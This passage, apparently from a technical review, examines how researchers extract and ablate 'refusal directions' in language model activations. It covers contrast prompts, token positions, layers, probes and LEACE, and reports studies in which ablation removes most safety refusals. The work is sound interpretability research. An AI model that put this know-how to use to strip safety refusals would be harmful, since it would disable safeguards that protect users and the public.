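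Ablation gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues tested the safety direction in Gemma on 47 prompts per category, all of which the unedited model had refused. The refusal rate therefore started at 1.0, rather than the 0.5 of the balanced test set used for steering. Ablating the direction lowered it to between 0 and 0.15 in the safety and policy categories, and to between 0.34 and 0.45 in the other four.

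Ablating the safety direction also removed more than half of the model's refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond its abilities. Joad and colleagues stress the refusals that remained, as evidence that non-safety refusals depend on more than the safety direction, but the lost refusals matter just as much for specificity. A model that no longer says it can't hear an audio file may invent what is on the recording. The cosines between the directions were a poor guide to this loss. When two directions have a cosine of 0.13, ablating one leaves nearly all of the other in place, yet about two-thirds of the refusals of incomplete requests disappeared.

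The other two models received the prompts that Gemma had refused, so their refusal rates before ablation are unknown. After ablation, Llama still refused 43% of the safety prompts from one dataset, about the same rate as in three of the non-safety categories, so the division between safety and other refusals is less clear in Llama.

Another test ablated the 11 directions one at a time and measured how many refusals disappeared across prompts from all categories. In Gemma, ablating any of ten directions removed 4% or less, and ablating the other removed 14%. The range was 14% to 39% in Llama and about 1% to over 70% in Qwen. So although adding almost any of the directions can cause refusals, ablating just one often doesn't prevent them.

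This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier test on Gemma, where ablating a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals. In the pooled test, the direction from WildGuardMix, a general safety dataset, removed only 1.8% of refusals, while a direction from another sample of the same dataset removed 75.8%. The two tests may have used different samples. If so, the term "the safety direction" is too imprecise, even when the report names the dataset.

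Joad and colleagues also report that a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppresses refusals broadly, which they take as evidence of a common core. In their summary table, this direction removes 70% to 87% of refusals, but the results in the appendix average only 35% to 46% for such mixtures. The higher figures match results for other selections of prompts, and the one for Qwen matches a set drawn from WildGuardMix alone. The mixture results are therefore weaker evidence of a common core than the summary suggests.

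### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model can also decline because it doesn't know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared this kind of refusal with safety refusals, using much more closely matched prompts. Their dataset has 213 groups of four prompts. In one group, the prompts that should draw refusals ask for the phone numbers of a character in a novel and a named neighbour. The matching controls ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

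Each control had to begin the same way as its refused counterpart and keep the same key terms. At least half of the distinct words in the two prompts had to appear in both. Son and colleagues then kept only the groups where all six of their models refused the first two prompts and answered the controls. The six were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each in its original form and in a version they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

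The cosine between the knowledge direction and the safety direction was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. By the ablation formula, removing one would leave 37% to 51% of an activation along the other. This is a prediction about activations, because Son and colleagues only added the directions and never ablated them. Adding the directions generally raised refusals of the control prompts, strongly in the retrained Llama and only slightly in the retrained Gemma.

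Even this design leaves a possible confound. The instructions for writing the controls recommended public institutions for both kinds of refusal, as in the phone number example. Part of the shared direction could therefore represent the difference between obscure or private targets and well-known public ones. Son and colleagues checked whether shared templates explained the similarity between the two kinds of refused prompt. The refused prompts resembled each other less than the controls did at every layer, which counts against that explanation. But both sets of controls could still differ from the refused prompts in the same way.

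Son and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that work on activations. A probe trained to tell safety refusals from their controls was right on 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts, but one trained on knowledge refusals was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. They infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe trained on knowledge refusals learned to spot the made-up or unverifiable things those prompts mention, which wouldn't help it with safety prompts.

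The asymmetry also appeared in two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and in a second dataset of 125 matched examples, but its cause is still unknown.

### Does matching the topic help?

The evidence conflicts on whether harmless prompts that closely match the harmful ones give a different direction from generic ones. In an informal 2026 replication on Qwen 1.8B, switching from generic harmless prompts to ones that differed from the harmful prompts mainly in intent changed the direction and its effects very little. But Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, reports that topic-matched prompts failed to give working directions in one 2B model, in a test with only ten prompts. The Qwen replication also found that batching (running several prompts at once, with filler tokens added to the shorter ones) made little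 difference, since the directions with and without it had cosine similarities above 0.95 at nearly every layer.

Matching can fail because it cancels whatever the two sets share, including any shared part of the target. In the earlier example of the runner whose knee feels fine, a cautious model might still add "stop if you feel pain", because the topic of exercise also makes it cautious. Both prompts then evoke some caution, and the subtraction removes the part they share.

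Some invented numbers show when this matters. Suppose that the two sets differ by the following amounts along three directions at right angles to each other, where "other" includes the random error from using a limited number of prompts:

| Contrast | Caution | Topic | Other | Cosine with caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different topics | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Same topic, caution unaffected | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
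| Same topic, caution mostly cancelled | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |

Each cosine is the caution difference divided by the length of the whole vector, so the cosine in the top row is 4/√(16 + 9 + 1), or 0.78. Matching greatly improves the direction if it preserves the caution difference, but makes the direction worse if it removes three-quarters of that difference along with the topic. In this example, matching helps as long as at least 32% of the caution difference remains.

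Directional ablation rescales the difference vector to length one, so its original length doesn't matter in itself. But rescaling a short vector also magnifies its error. Matching pairs can shorten the vector, but it also reduces some of the error, because random variation in topic affects both prompts in a pair and cancels out. Whether matching improves or worsens the direction depends on which effect is larger, which can vary with the model and the behaviour.

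Son and colleagues' matched directions did raise refusals when added, so close matching doesn't always destroy the signal. But none of these experiments compared collateral damage with and without matching, the comparison that matters most for specificity. If a matched direction affects the target less, it may be a worse direction, or it may have lost an effect that came from the topic.

### How many prompts are enough?

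Random error in the direction shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so using four times as many prompts halves it. Joad and colleagues measured this error in Gemma. They computed a reference direction from 11,872 refused harmful prompts and 8,048 answered harmless ones, then drew 100 samples with 32 prompts of each kind. The directions computed from these samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the reference, and the lowest was 0.90.

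Even at a cosine as high as 0.96, ablation leaks 27% of each feature into the other, by the earlier calculation for an impure direction. If the discrepancy were entirely random error, using 128 prompts of each kind would raise the cosine to about 0.99 and reduce the leak to about 14%.

More prompts from the same source can't correct a bias in that source. When Joad and colleagues built the reference direction from a different dataset, XSTest, its average cosine similarity with directions from the original data fell to 0.70. Changing the dataset changed the direction much more than redrawing a small sample did.

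They also repeated their steering experiment in Gemma with up to 128 prompts per category instead of 32, and refusal rates moved by no more than 4 percentage points. This is a weak test of stability, because the model refused nearly everything at that steering strength. Ablation in Qwen 7B was far more sensitive to the sample. Across five random draws from the mixture of categories, each with 33 refused prompts, the share of refusals removed ranged from 17% to 64%. A report should therefore give the spread over several draws.

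### Testing a contrast for leaks

The easiest test, which requires no activations, is to train a simple classifier to separate the two sets using only prompt length, punctuation and common words. If the classifier succeeds, the direction may well include those features. Failure is less informative, because the model can represent differences that these features don't capture.

The next step is to measure known confounds directly. Comparing two harmless topics, such as cooking and travel, gives a topic direction. A high cosine between it and the supposed behaviour direction suggests that topic has leaked into the behaviour direction. This is how *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* detected the leak in its lopsided set. The test finds only the confounds the researcher thought to measure.

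Another approach is to change the prompts and check whether the effect persists. Venkatesh and Kurapath set aside 50 prompts for testing, some of which change the topic or genre. A formality vector taken from work emails should still change the formality of a story about a picnic. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* tests its vectors under a different rule from the one used to extract them, to find out whether they improve the reasoning or merely favour one label.

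In the first of two tests for topic, Joad and colleagues had a language model label the topic of every refused prompt. This produced 18 topics, none of which accounted for more than 12% of the prompts. Politics and law appeared in all 11 categories, so no category consists of a single topic, but the proportions still differ between categories. The labels cover only the refused prompts, so they can't show whether the harmless pool had a different mix.

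In their other, more direct test, they rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, rebuilt the directions, and steered Gemma with them on 50 harmful prompts. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26. Two other rewrites of safety prompts had no such effect. Three rewrites that turned other prompts into safety prompts raised safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, but with only 50 prompts, this increase could be partly chance. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, though only one of the six rewrites clearly supports this.

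Shuffling labels can show whether a direction is stronger than chance, but only if the researcher shuffles the right labels. Son and colleagues swap the knowledge and safety labels within each group of four prompts. After enough swaps, both averages contain a similar mixture of the two kinds of refusal, so their directions become more alike. This can show that the two kinds differ, but not that they share a direction. To test whether a contrast captures anything consistent, a researcher could instead swap the refused prompt and its control at random within each pair, and check that the difference of means becomes much shorter.

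Finally, readers need to know that the published direction came from the published prompts. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* recomputes the difference for each pair, averages the results and compares the average with the stored direction. A low cosine similarity means that the prompts, the settings or the stored file don't match the description. A high one confirms only that the description is accurate, because a direction computed from pairs that also differ in topic would reproduce just as well.

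## Choosing the token position and the layer

After choosing the prompts, a researcher has to decide at which token position and layer to compare their activations. A 32-layer model produces 800 activations for a 20-token request followed by five template tokens (25 × 32). Because requests differ in length, a token in the middle of one has no natural counterpart in another, so researchers usually compare activations at or after the end of the request. Even there, the same prompts give a different vector at each position and layer.

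### What a token position can hold

A chat model computes each token's activation only from that token and the ones before it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a harmless request about how to "kill the lights in my room". The activation at "kill" is the same whether the next words are "the lights" or something alarming, so it can't encode whether the whole request is harmful. The last token of the request is the earliest position where the activation can encode this.

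The last token of a request may be a question mark, a full stop or an ordinary word, and the activation partly reflects which one it is. If the harmful and harmless prompts tend to end differently, the difference of means at this position will include punctuation. In the samples of five harmful and five harmless training prompts that Arditi and colleagues print, two of the harmless prompts end in a full stop and none of the harmful ones do. The post-instruction tokens avoid this problem because they are identical for every prompt, so their own contribution cancels in the subtraction.

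Positions also differ in what the model has to predict next. At the last template token, the model predicts the first word of its reply, so the activation there must help it choose between, say, "I" and "Sure". At earlier template tokens, the template fixes the next token, so information about the request is useful only because later tokens can draw on it. A direction extracted at the last template token will therefore probably reflect more of the reply's wording, while one extracted at the end of the request will probably reflect more of what the request is about.

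### Harm at the end of the request, refusal in the template

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two positions hold different information in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They first deleted the post-instruction tokens, so that each model replied directly after the request. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. The template tokens evidently contribute to refusal, though deleting them also gives the model a prompt format that its chat training didn't use, which could weaken refusals by itself.

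In most prompt sets, the harmful prompts are also the refused ones, so harm and refusal can't be told apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions: harmful requests that the model answered, and harmless requests that it refused, usually because they contained an alarming word. At each layer they averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts and those of answered harmless prompts, then scored each exception h by

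s = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of answered harmless)

A positive score means that the exception is closer to the refused harmful prompts. The average scores gave opposite results at the two positions:

| Exception | Closer to, at the last request token | Closer to, at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

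Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template clustered by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, the clustering by refusal appeared only in the later layers. They also scored the positions in between and two tokens before the end of the request. The last request token was the only position where both the harmful requests that the model accepted and the harmless ones that it refused clustered by harm in all three models.

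They then computed a "harmfulness direction" at the last request token and a refusal direction at the last template token, mostly from the same kinds of prompt. In Llama 2, the two had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. By the ablation formula, removing one would leave 99% of an activation along the other. Moving the measurement by a few tokens can therefore produce an almost entirely different direction.

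### Do the two directions do different things?

In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9, its best layer, caused refusals on 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 caused refusals on 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. Refusal counts can't show whether a direction made the model represent the request as harmful or only made it refuse.

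To distinguish between these explanations, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. If the model wrongly judged a harmless request to be harmful, its answer would change from "No" to "Certainly", which is the reverse of the change from an affirmative to a negative word when it starts refusing.

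| Request | Correct answer | After the harmfulness edit | After the refusal edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, direction added | "No" | Shifts to "Certainly" | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful, direction subtracted | "Certainly" | Shifts to "No" | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

These results are for Qwen2, and Llama 3 behaved similarly. They are good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but weaker evidence for Zhao and colleagues' interpretation that the refusal direction does not affect the model's judgement of harm. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", so the direction seems to affect the choice between affirmative and negative words. Such an effect would push the answer towards the correct one in both rows of the table, and could hide a change in judgement.

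Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the added question, but applied the refusal direction to the whole input, including the template. When they restricted the refusal direction to the earlier tokens as well, it had almost no effect on Qwen2's answers. This supports their interpretation, since an edit that made the request itself look more or less harmful should have changed the answers when applied to those tokens.

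All of these tests add or subtract a fixed vector, so they don't show how ablating the refusal direction at every layer would affect a model's ability to recognise harm. The low cosine gives some reason to expect a small effect, but in Joad and colleagues' results for Gemma, a low cosine between two directions didn't prevent a large side effect.

### How clean is the split?

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the last template token holds more than the decision to refuse. They trained models to answer harmful requests, then computed the difference in activations at that token between harmful requests the models now answered and harmless ones. Adding this difference vector to other harmless requests produced high refusal rates. If the token held only the decision, the vector should have contained little related to refusal, because the models answered both kinds of request.

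Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra training barely changed the refusal representation. It also means that the last template token distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones even when the model treats them alike. The 2024 study supports this with its finding that its directions already pick out harm in base models. A direction taken from the end of the template probably represents refusal more than harmfulness, but it is unlikely to represent refusal alone.

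The mix of topics in the prompts should also matter more when the direction is extracted at the end of the request. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for several categories of harm in Qwen2. For the category covering hate, harassment and violence, the refusal direction had an average cosine of 0.89 with those of the other categories, compared with only 0.6 for the harmfulness direction. In the question test on this category, subtracting its own harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No" for every request. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for 32% of requests, and subtracting an average over all categories did so for 52%.

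Zhao and colleagues call their paper an existence proof and note that the two concepts could be interleaved in other ways. The models they studied had 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact split between positions may differ in newer ones.

### The positions and layers in the 2024 study

Arditi and colleagues considered only the post-instruction tokens and let a selection rule pick the position and layer. These are the results, with layers numbered from 0:

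| Model | Token position | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | Last | 15 of 24 | 63% |
| Qwen 7B | Last | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| Qwen 14B | Last | 23 of 40 | 58% |
| Qwen 72B | Last | 62 of 80 | 78% |
| Yi 6B | Fifth from last | 20 of 32 | 63% |
| Yi 34B | Last | 37 of 60 | 62% |
| Gemma 2B | Second from last | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Gemma 7B | Last | 14 of 28 | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | Last | 14 of 32 | 44% |
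| Llama 2 13B | Last | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B | Last | 21 of 80 | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fifth from last | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | Fifth from last | 25 of 80 | 31% |

The selected direction came from the last token in nine of the 13 models, and its depth ranged from 26% to 78% of the way through the layers. Neither the token position nor the depth carries over reliably between models in the same family. The two Yi models share a chat template, but their directions come from opposite ends of it. Among the Llama 2 models, the direction is deepest in the middle-sized model and shallowest in the largest.

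In the Yi and Llama 3 templates, the fifth token from the end is the marker that closes the user's turn, directly after the request. If the model represents harm most strongly at the end of the request, the published "refusal directions" for Llama 3 could reflect harm more than the ones for Qwen do. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but Zhao and colleagues' results show that moving the position by one token can matter.

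The table gives only the top choice for each model, so some of the spread may come from near ties. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that in Llama 3.1 8B, the first and last of the five template tokens both gave more effective directions than the three between them. A slightly different set of validation prompts could presumably switch the choice from one end of the template to the other.

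The selection rule excluded the last fifth of each model's layers, which leaves layer 63 as the latest candidate in an 80-layer model. Qwen 72B's direction comes from layer 62, so without this limit the rule might have selected a later layer.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Many recent models write a reasoning trace before they answer, so the last template token no longer comes directly before the reply. The trace often starts with a word like "Okay", whether or not a refusal follows. Traces also differ in length and content, so the 200th token of one doesn't correspond to the 200th token of another.

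*From Latents to Wires* adapts the 2024 recipe to this case. Its baseline experiments use Qwen3.5 4B and GLM-4.7-Flash and target one narrow kind of refusal, refusing requests for fictional adult content. With reasoning off, the procedure compares every template position after the request (nine in Qwen and two in GLM) at every layer except the last fifth. With reasoning on, GLM first writes a trace for each prompt. The procedure then reads activations only at the token that closes the trace, which every output has, so it searches only over layers.

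The change moved the chosen layer of the same GLM model from 19 to 29. By the closing token, the model has processed its own reasoning as well as the request. In the paper's main method, a language model marks the earliest wording in each output that reveals the target. Across four tasks with reasoning on, 96 of its 97 distinct marks fell inside the reasoning trace. For refusal, this means the model has often written its decision before the trace closes, so a direction extracted from the closing token may partly represent that the model has just written that it should refuse.

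This makes it harder to control what the direction contains. *From Latents to Wires* pairs each refused prompt with an answered one of the same form and subject, but it can't match the traces. If traces that end in refusal are shorter, or quote policy more often, the difference of means at the closing token will include trace length or policy language. The protocol also caps traces at 2,048 tokens and inserts the closing token when a model runs over. Activations may differ after interrupted and finished traces, which matters if interruptions are more common in one group of prompts than the other.

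The directions worked about equally well with reasoning off and on. Ablation left one refusal among ten held-out requests with reasoning off and none with it on, which is too small a difference to interpret. Scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, rose by 0.9 points with reasoning off and fell by 1.9 with it on. Each direction came from five refused prompts and five answered ones, so the move from layer 19 to layer 29 could partly reflect the small sample. Repeating the extraction with several sets of prompts would show whether the layer depends on the reasoning mode.

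Extracting the direction at the template tokens before the reasoning trace would keep the model's own text out of the activations, but would miss any decision the model reaches while reasoning. Averaging over the whole trace, as an earlier study of reasoning models did for one of its directions, includes that decision but mixes it with everything else the model wrote. Reports on reasoning models therefore need to state whether reasoning was on during extraction and during testing of the edit.

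### Reading at one layer and removing at all of them

The layer in the table above is only where Arditi and colleagues measured the direction. They subtracted it at the start of every layer and again between the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. In Llama 3 8B, they measured the direction at layer 12 on one template token and removed it at 64 points for every token of the prompt and the reply.

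When they add the vector to cause refusals, they add it only at the layer it came from, as do Wang and colleagues. One layer is enough because the addition carries forward to later layers.

The difference of means at layer 12 doesn't show what the same direction represents at layer 3 or layer 28. The residual stream carries each layer's output forward, so neighbouring layers should have fairly similar directions. But every layer adds something new, so the similarity should fall as the layers get further apart.

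Wang and colleagues' results fit this expectation. They translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages and extracted a refusal direction for each language. They compared each direction with the difference of means in the other languages, at every layer and post-instruction token. In Llama 3.1 8B the similarity consistently peaked around layer 12, which is also where the 2024 study found its direction for Llama 3 8B. Changing the layer mattered more than changing the language, which made little difference at the same layer and token position. However, every comparison was between languages, so the two effects are partly mixed.

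Some invented cosines show what a mismatch between layers could mean for an edit that removes a direction from layer 12:

| Layer | Cosine with the local difference of means | Local difference removed | Part of the removed direction that is something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 4% | 96% |
| 12 | 1.0 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.7 | 49% | 51% |
| 28 | 0.4 | 16% | 84% |

The percentages are squared cosines and their complements. At layer 4, the edit removes almost none of the difference between the prompt sets, and nearly all of the direction it deletes is unrelated to that difference. If ordinary text has a large component along that direction there, the edit will damage the model's processing of ordinary text for no benefit.

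The percentages for later layers may make the edit look less effective than it is. If layer 20 builds its signal from the one at layer 12, removing the earlier signal prevents the later one from forming, so the edit can succeed even when the cosine at layer 20 is low. If layer 20 computes its signal independently, half of that signal survives. Cosines can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher has to run the edited model and measure the difference of means again at each later layer.

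A similar test can show which layers cause the damage. One could ablate a formality direction in one block of layers at a time and measure the change in formality and the KL divergence on unrelated prompts. If ablating a block hardly affects formality but causes a large divergence, that would suggest the direction has another function there. Papers usually report a single figure for the all-layer edit, which doesn't show these differences between blocks.

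### Why late layers can block words instead of concepts

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and takes its dot product with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each dot product is that token's score, and a higher score means a higher probability. In the last few layers, the residual stream therefore mostly encodes which words the model is about to write.

Suppose that a model tends to start its replies with "I" on the harmful prompts and with "Sure" on the harmless ones. At the end of the network, the difference of means will then point roughly from the vector for "Sure" towards the vector for "I". Treat the vocabulary vectors as having length one and being at right angles to each other, which real ones are only approximately. Ablating the direction then replaces the scores of the two words with their average:

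| First word | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (as in "I cannot") | 6 | 4 | 72% | 21% |
| "Unfortunately" | 5 | 5 | 27% | 58% |
| "Sure" | 2 | 4 | 1% | 21% |

The edit has blocked a word, but the model will usually still refuse. The combined probability of the two refusing openings falls from 99% to 79%. However, a refusal measure that counts only "I" falls from 0.95 to −1.3 in log-odds, which wrongly suggests that the model has become willing to answer.

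The same edit applies at every other position, including in text unrelated to refusal. In a story that continues from "My sister and", the scores for the next word might be 5 for "I", 4 for "her" and 0 for "Sure". After ablation, "I" and "Sure" both score 2.5, so "her" becomes the most likely word.

Arditi and colleagues exclude the last fifth of the layers for this reason. They want a higher-level feature, and they point out that one could suppress refusals just by blocking the tokens that begin them. The limit is a sensible precaution, but the 80% cutoff is arbitrary, and the shift from concepts to words may begin earlier.

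### Leakage between kinds of refusal

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* found signs of such a shift in Gemma 2 9B. The paper compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its system prompt. For each kind of refusal, it switched off the 250 SAE latents most associated with that kind, at layers 9, 20 and 31. This edit is broader than subtracting one direction, so the results are only indirect evidence about directional ablation. A judge model rated how far each reply complied, from 0 to 5.

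At layer 20, the edit for harmful requests raised compliance with them by 0.85 points and changed compliance on the questions about the model by only 0.05. At layer 31, it raised compliance by 0.75 on harmful requests and by 0.65 on the questions about the model, so it was no longer specific to one kind of refusal.

The paper suggests that layer 31 deals more with producing the language of refusal than with the type of request. That would explain why the edit at this layer changed the wording of refusals. It would also explain the leakage, since both kinds of refusal use much of the same language.

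Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so layer 31 is 74% of the way through and would pass the 2024 study's limit, which excludes the last fifth of the layers. Choosing a layer within that limit doesn't guarantee a direction that is specific to one kind of refusal.

The evidence for leakage is weak, however. The paper used 10 to 20 test prompts per category, and the 95% confidence interval for the leak (0.05 to 1.35) overlaps the interval at layer 20 (−0.25 to 0.35). Three layers are also too few to show where the change begins.

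A separate experiment in the same paper gives another reason for caution about late layers. Adding a refusal direction at layer 20 left the text coherent at every strength tested. At layers 25, 28 and 31 the text broke down at lower strengths, and at layer 31 every reply was degenerate at 1.5 times the natural strength. When the change is made later, fewer layers remain to absorb it before it reaches the output. Dang and Ngo similarly found that ablation at the last layer of the same model often caused repetition.

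### Why separating two classes isn't enough

Picking the layer where the two prompt sets are furthest apart requires no edited model or generated text, but that layer may not affect the behaviour in question, because a model can carry information that it doesn't use for that behaviour. For example, the activations for a German request and an English one probably differ at nearly every layer, and a simple classifier could tell them apart, but changing the German component at layer 5 might not change the language of the reply.

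Good separation may be meaningless when there are few prompts. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* fits each of its classifiers to 10 prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions. With so few points in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can perfectly separate almost any two groups, even random ones. The paper acknowledges this and relies on its interventions for evidence that the directions matter.

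The paper chose which latents to switch off by how differently they responded to harmful and ordinary prompts, but in its layer comparison, switching off the latents for harmful requests at layer 9 had almost no effect.

In Zhao and colleagues' results, too, how well each layer separated the prompts did not show where steering would work best. At the last request token, the activations were mostly grouped by harm across all layers of all three models. Steering with the harmfulness direction depended much more on the layer, and worked best at layer 9 in the two Llama models and at around layer 13 in Qwen2.

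Wang and colleagues measured separation at the layer that their refusal directions came from, using the silhouette score. For each activation, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all activations. If a is 3 and b is 4, the score is 0.25. Scores near 1 mean well-separated groups, and scores near 0 mean that the groups overlap. These are the scores for harmful and harmless prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, with the share of harmful requests that the unedited model answered:

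| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 2% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 83% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 12% |
| German | 0.22 | 4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts is a key reason why models refuse less reliably outside English. The comparison between English and the other languages fits this, but Yoruba is an exception, with the second-highest separation score and by far the fewest refusals. They explain that the harmful Yoruba prompts are tightly grouped, which raises the score even though they aren't far from the harmless ones. Yoruba is also an exception in Qwen 2.5 7B, and it has the lowest score only in Gemma 2 9B.

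German is the opposite of Yoruba, where good separation didn't produce refusals. German prompts are the least separated in the table, yet the model refuses nearly all the harmful ones. Ablating the German direction also reduced refusals in the other languages in which the model normally refuses, much as ablating the Chinese and Thai directions did. So a direction can control a behaviour even at a layer where harmful and harmless prompts overlap considerably.

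*From Latents to Wires* cites a related 2023 result on fact editing, in which Hase and colleagues found that the layers where a tracing method locates a fact barely predicted the layers where editing it succeeds. For an ablation direction, a more reliable way to choose the layer is to apply the edit with the direction from each layer in turn and record both the target behaviour and the damage, using a random direction at each layer as a control.

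## Difference of means, probes and erasure methods compared

After choosing the prompts, token position and layer, a researcher has two sets of activations and must derive one direction from them. Most of the studies above subtract one set's mean from the other's. Other options are to train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart and use its weight vector, take a direction from a sparse autoencoder, or search for one by optimisation. These methods can return very different directions for the same activations.

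### Why a probe and a difference of means disagree

Let d be the mean gap, the difference of means before rescaling to length one. Let S be the within-class covariance, a matrix describing how activations vary among prompts in the same set. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry of the activation vector, and its other positions measure how strongly two entries rise and fall together. For simplicity, we assume S is the same for both sets.

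A linear probe with weights w gives each activation x the score w·x. The average scores of the two sets differ by w·d, and the scores within each set have variance wᵀSw. A good probe makes the gap large compared with the spread, so the ideal weights maximise

(w·d)² / (wᵀSw)

Multiplying w by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so we can fix wᵀSw at 1 and maximise w·d. At the maximum, Sw points along d, so w points along S⁻¹d. If all entries vary equally and independently, S is a multiple of the identity matrix and the two methods agree, but otherwise they usually differ.

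Take an activation with only two entries, where

S = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and d = (1, 0)

Suppose the first entry is one unit higher on average when the model is about to add a warning, and both entries rise when the topic is medical. The second entry has the same average in both sets, so it can't detect caution by itself, but a high value suggests a medical topic, which lets the probe discount part of the first entry. The probe's direction, S⁻¹d, is (2.78, −2.22), or about (0.78, −0.62) at length one. If the activations are normally distributed and the sets are the same size, this probe classifies 80% of them correctly, compared with 69% for the first entry alone.

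The same property that makes the probe a better classifier makes it a worse ablation direction. Ablating (0.78, −0.62) changes the mean gap from (1, 0) to (0.39, 0.49). This leaves 62% of the gap's length and moves much of it into the second entry, where the sets' means didn't differ before. A new probe fitted after the edit would still be right 59% of the time. Ablating d leaves no gap, and a new probe would do no better than chance.

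### Patterns and filters

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in brain recordings. A pattern shows how strongly a signal appears in each measurement channel, while a filter is a set of weights for combining the channels to recover the signal. In the paper's simplest example, one channel records the signal plus a heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The filter is (1, −1), because subtracting the second channel from the first removes the heartbeat. The pattern is (1, 0), because the second channel contains none of the signal.

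They warn that a surgeon who used filter weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue, and ablating a probe direction carries a similar risk. In another of their examples, the best filter gives an uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. By the ablation formula, removing that filter's direction would leave 89% of the mean gap.

The mean gap is a pattern, and the ideal probe's weights are a filter. Haufe and colleagues show that multiplying a filter by the data's covariance matrix gives the corresponding pattern. In the caution example, S times (0.78, −0.62) is (0.28, 0), which points along d again. Someone who has a probe but not the mean gap can therefore convert the probe's weights to a pattern before ablating, if they have activations to estimate the covariance from.

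The conversion is only as good as the probe, and it doesn't correct a flawed contrast.

### LEACE

Removing a concept from an activation involves deciding how much of the concept is there and what to subtract. A filter suits the first decision and a pattern suits the second, but directional ablation uses the same vector for both. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, introduced a method that uses one of each. LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. With two sets of activations, it replaces x with

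x' = x − d · [dᵀS⁻¹(x − m)] / [dᵀS⁻¹d]

where m is the mean of all the activations. The original formula uses the covariance of the two sets combined instead of S, but for two sets the result is the same.

In the caution example, LEACE subtracts d(x₁ − 0.8x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the two entries measured from the mean. Take an activation at (0.8, 1.0). Its second entry suggests a medical topic, and 0.8 is the first entry one would expect from the topic alone. LEACE leaves this activation as it is, while ablating d takes away the whole 0.8. The table compares the three edits, assuming sets of equal size and measuring everything from the mean:

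| Edit | Amount subtracted | Along | Mean gap left | (0.8, 1.0) becomes | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating the mean gap | x₁ | (1, 0) | 0% | (0, 1.0) | 1.25 |
| Ablating the probe direction | 0.78x₁ − 0.62x₂ | (0.78, −0.62) | 62% | (0.8, 1.0) | 0.37 |
| LEACE | x₁ − 0.8x₂ | (1, 0) | 0% | (0.8, 1.0) | 0.61 |

LEACE removes the whole gap while changing activations about half as much as ablating d does. Ablating the probe direction changes activations least, but only because it leaves most of the gap in place.

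### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose and colleagues prove that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when both sets have the same mean. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex. Equal means are sufficient because, by convexity, a linear predictor's average loss on a set is at least its loss at the set's mean. If the two means are equal, the predictor gives the same output at both, so it can't beat a constant.

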